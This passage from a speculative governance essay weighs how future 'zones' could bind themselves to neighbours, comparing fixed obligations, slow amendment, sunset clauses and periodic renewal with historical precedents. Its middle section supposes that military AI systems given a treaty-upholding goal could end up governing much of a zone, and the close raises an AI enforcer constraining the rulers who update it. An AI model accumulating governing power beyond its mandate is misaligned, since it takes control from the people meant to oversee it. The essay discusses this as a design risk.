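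Goldstein and Salib defend institutions that can correct themselves. Voters who don't know the best policy in advance can still recognise that things are going badly and remove those responsible. Goldstein and Salib think this matters more in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies are right and long-lived rulers could entrench bad ones. Their argument is persuasive about a zone's internal government but less reassuring to its neighbours, because voters can also elect a government that wants war. A fixed constitution is no more reassuring if it makes aggressive aims permanent, so neighbours should care about what a zone has made permanent as well as whether it can change.

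### Partial commitments

Several arrangements would make a zone more predictable without freezing everything about it.

| Arrangement | What neighbours can rely on | What later generations can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing only outward obligations | Borders, arms limits and bans on shared dangers | Everything else | Does nothing about cruelty inside the zone |
| Slow amendment | Long notice of any change | Everything, eventually | Frightened neighbours may use the notice to attack first |
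| Sunset clause | The rule until it expires | The rule lapses unless they adopt it again | Everyone prepares for the day it ends |
| Periodic renewal | The rule continues unless voters reject it | Any rule, at fixed intervals | People may keep a bad rule out of habit |

Fixing a zone's obligations to its neighbours gives them most of what they need, even if the zone's values later change. The Peace of Westphalia had a similar rule, under which a territory's public worship was to stay as it had been in 1624 even if its ruler converted. Forethought's essay suggests that two countries could give all their military and police AI systems the goal of upholding a treaty, provided each could examine the other's systems well enough to confirm that they had this goal. It is difficult to decide which matters such obligations should cover. Neighbours might consider a large new array of solar collectors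 a military threat, while the zone considered it a domestic power supply. An AI system that controlled the army and decided such questions could end up governing much of the zone.

Slow amendment works best if the delay is long enough for others to respond. In Norway, according to The Local, a proposed constitutional amendment can't be voted on until after the next general election, so the public can intervene. If two zones were 100 light years apart, the delay would have to exceed 200 years for a neighbour to hear of a proposal and reply before the vote. Advance notice is safest when the change would shift power gradually.

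Expiry dates suit internal rules better than they suit promises of peace. The US Constitution originally barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could lift that bar early. Congress's ban on the import took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed. Thomas Jefferson went much further in 1789, proposing that every constitution expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. A peace treaty with an expiry date would be dangerous for the same reason as a guardian with one.

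Periodic renewal avoids a sudden end, but it may change little. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. They may have been content with the constitution, or reluctant to reopen all of it at once.

Zones could combine these ideas by renewing a long promise well before it runs out. Suppose they agree to respect each other's borders for 1,000 years and vote every century on whether to reset the term to 1,000 years. A zone that voted against renewal would still be bound for another 900 years. Its neighbours would have time to strengthen their defences or negotiate, and no generation would have to bind its descendants forever.

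Rulers who could design the next generation of voters could defeat any renewal vote, and they could defeat an exit right by creating only minds that want to stay. So a zone that wanted to keep its constitution open to correction would have to limit what its rulers could build into new minds. Its AI enforcer would have to apply that limit to the same rulers who controlled the enforcer's updates.
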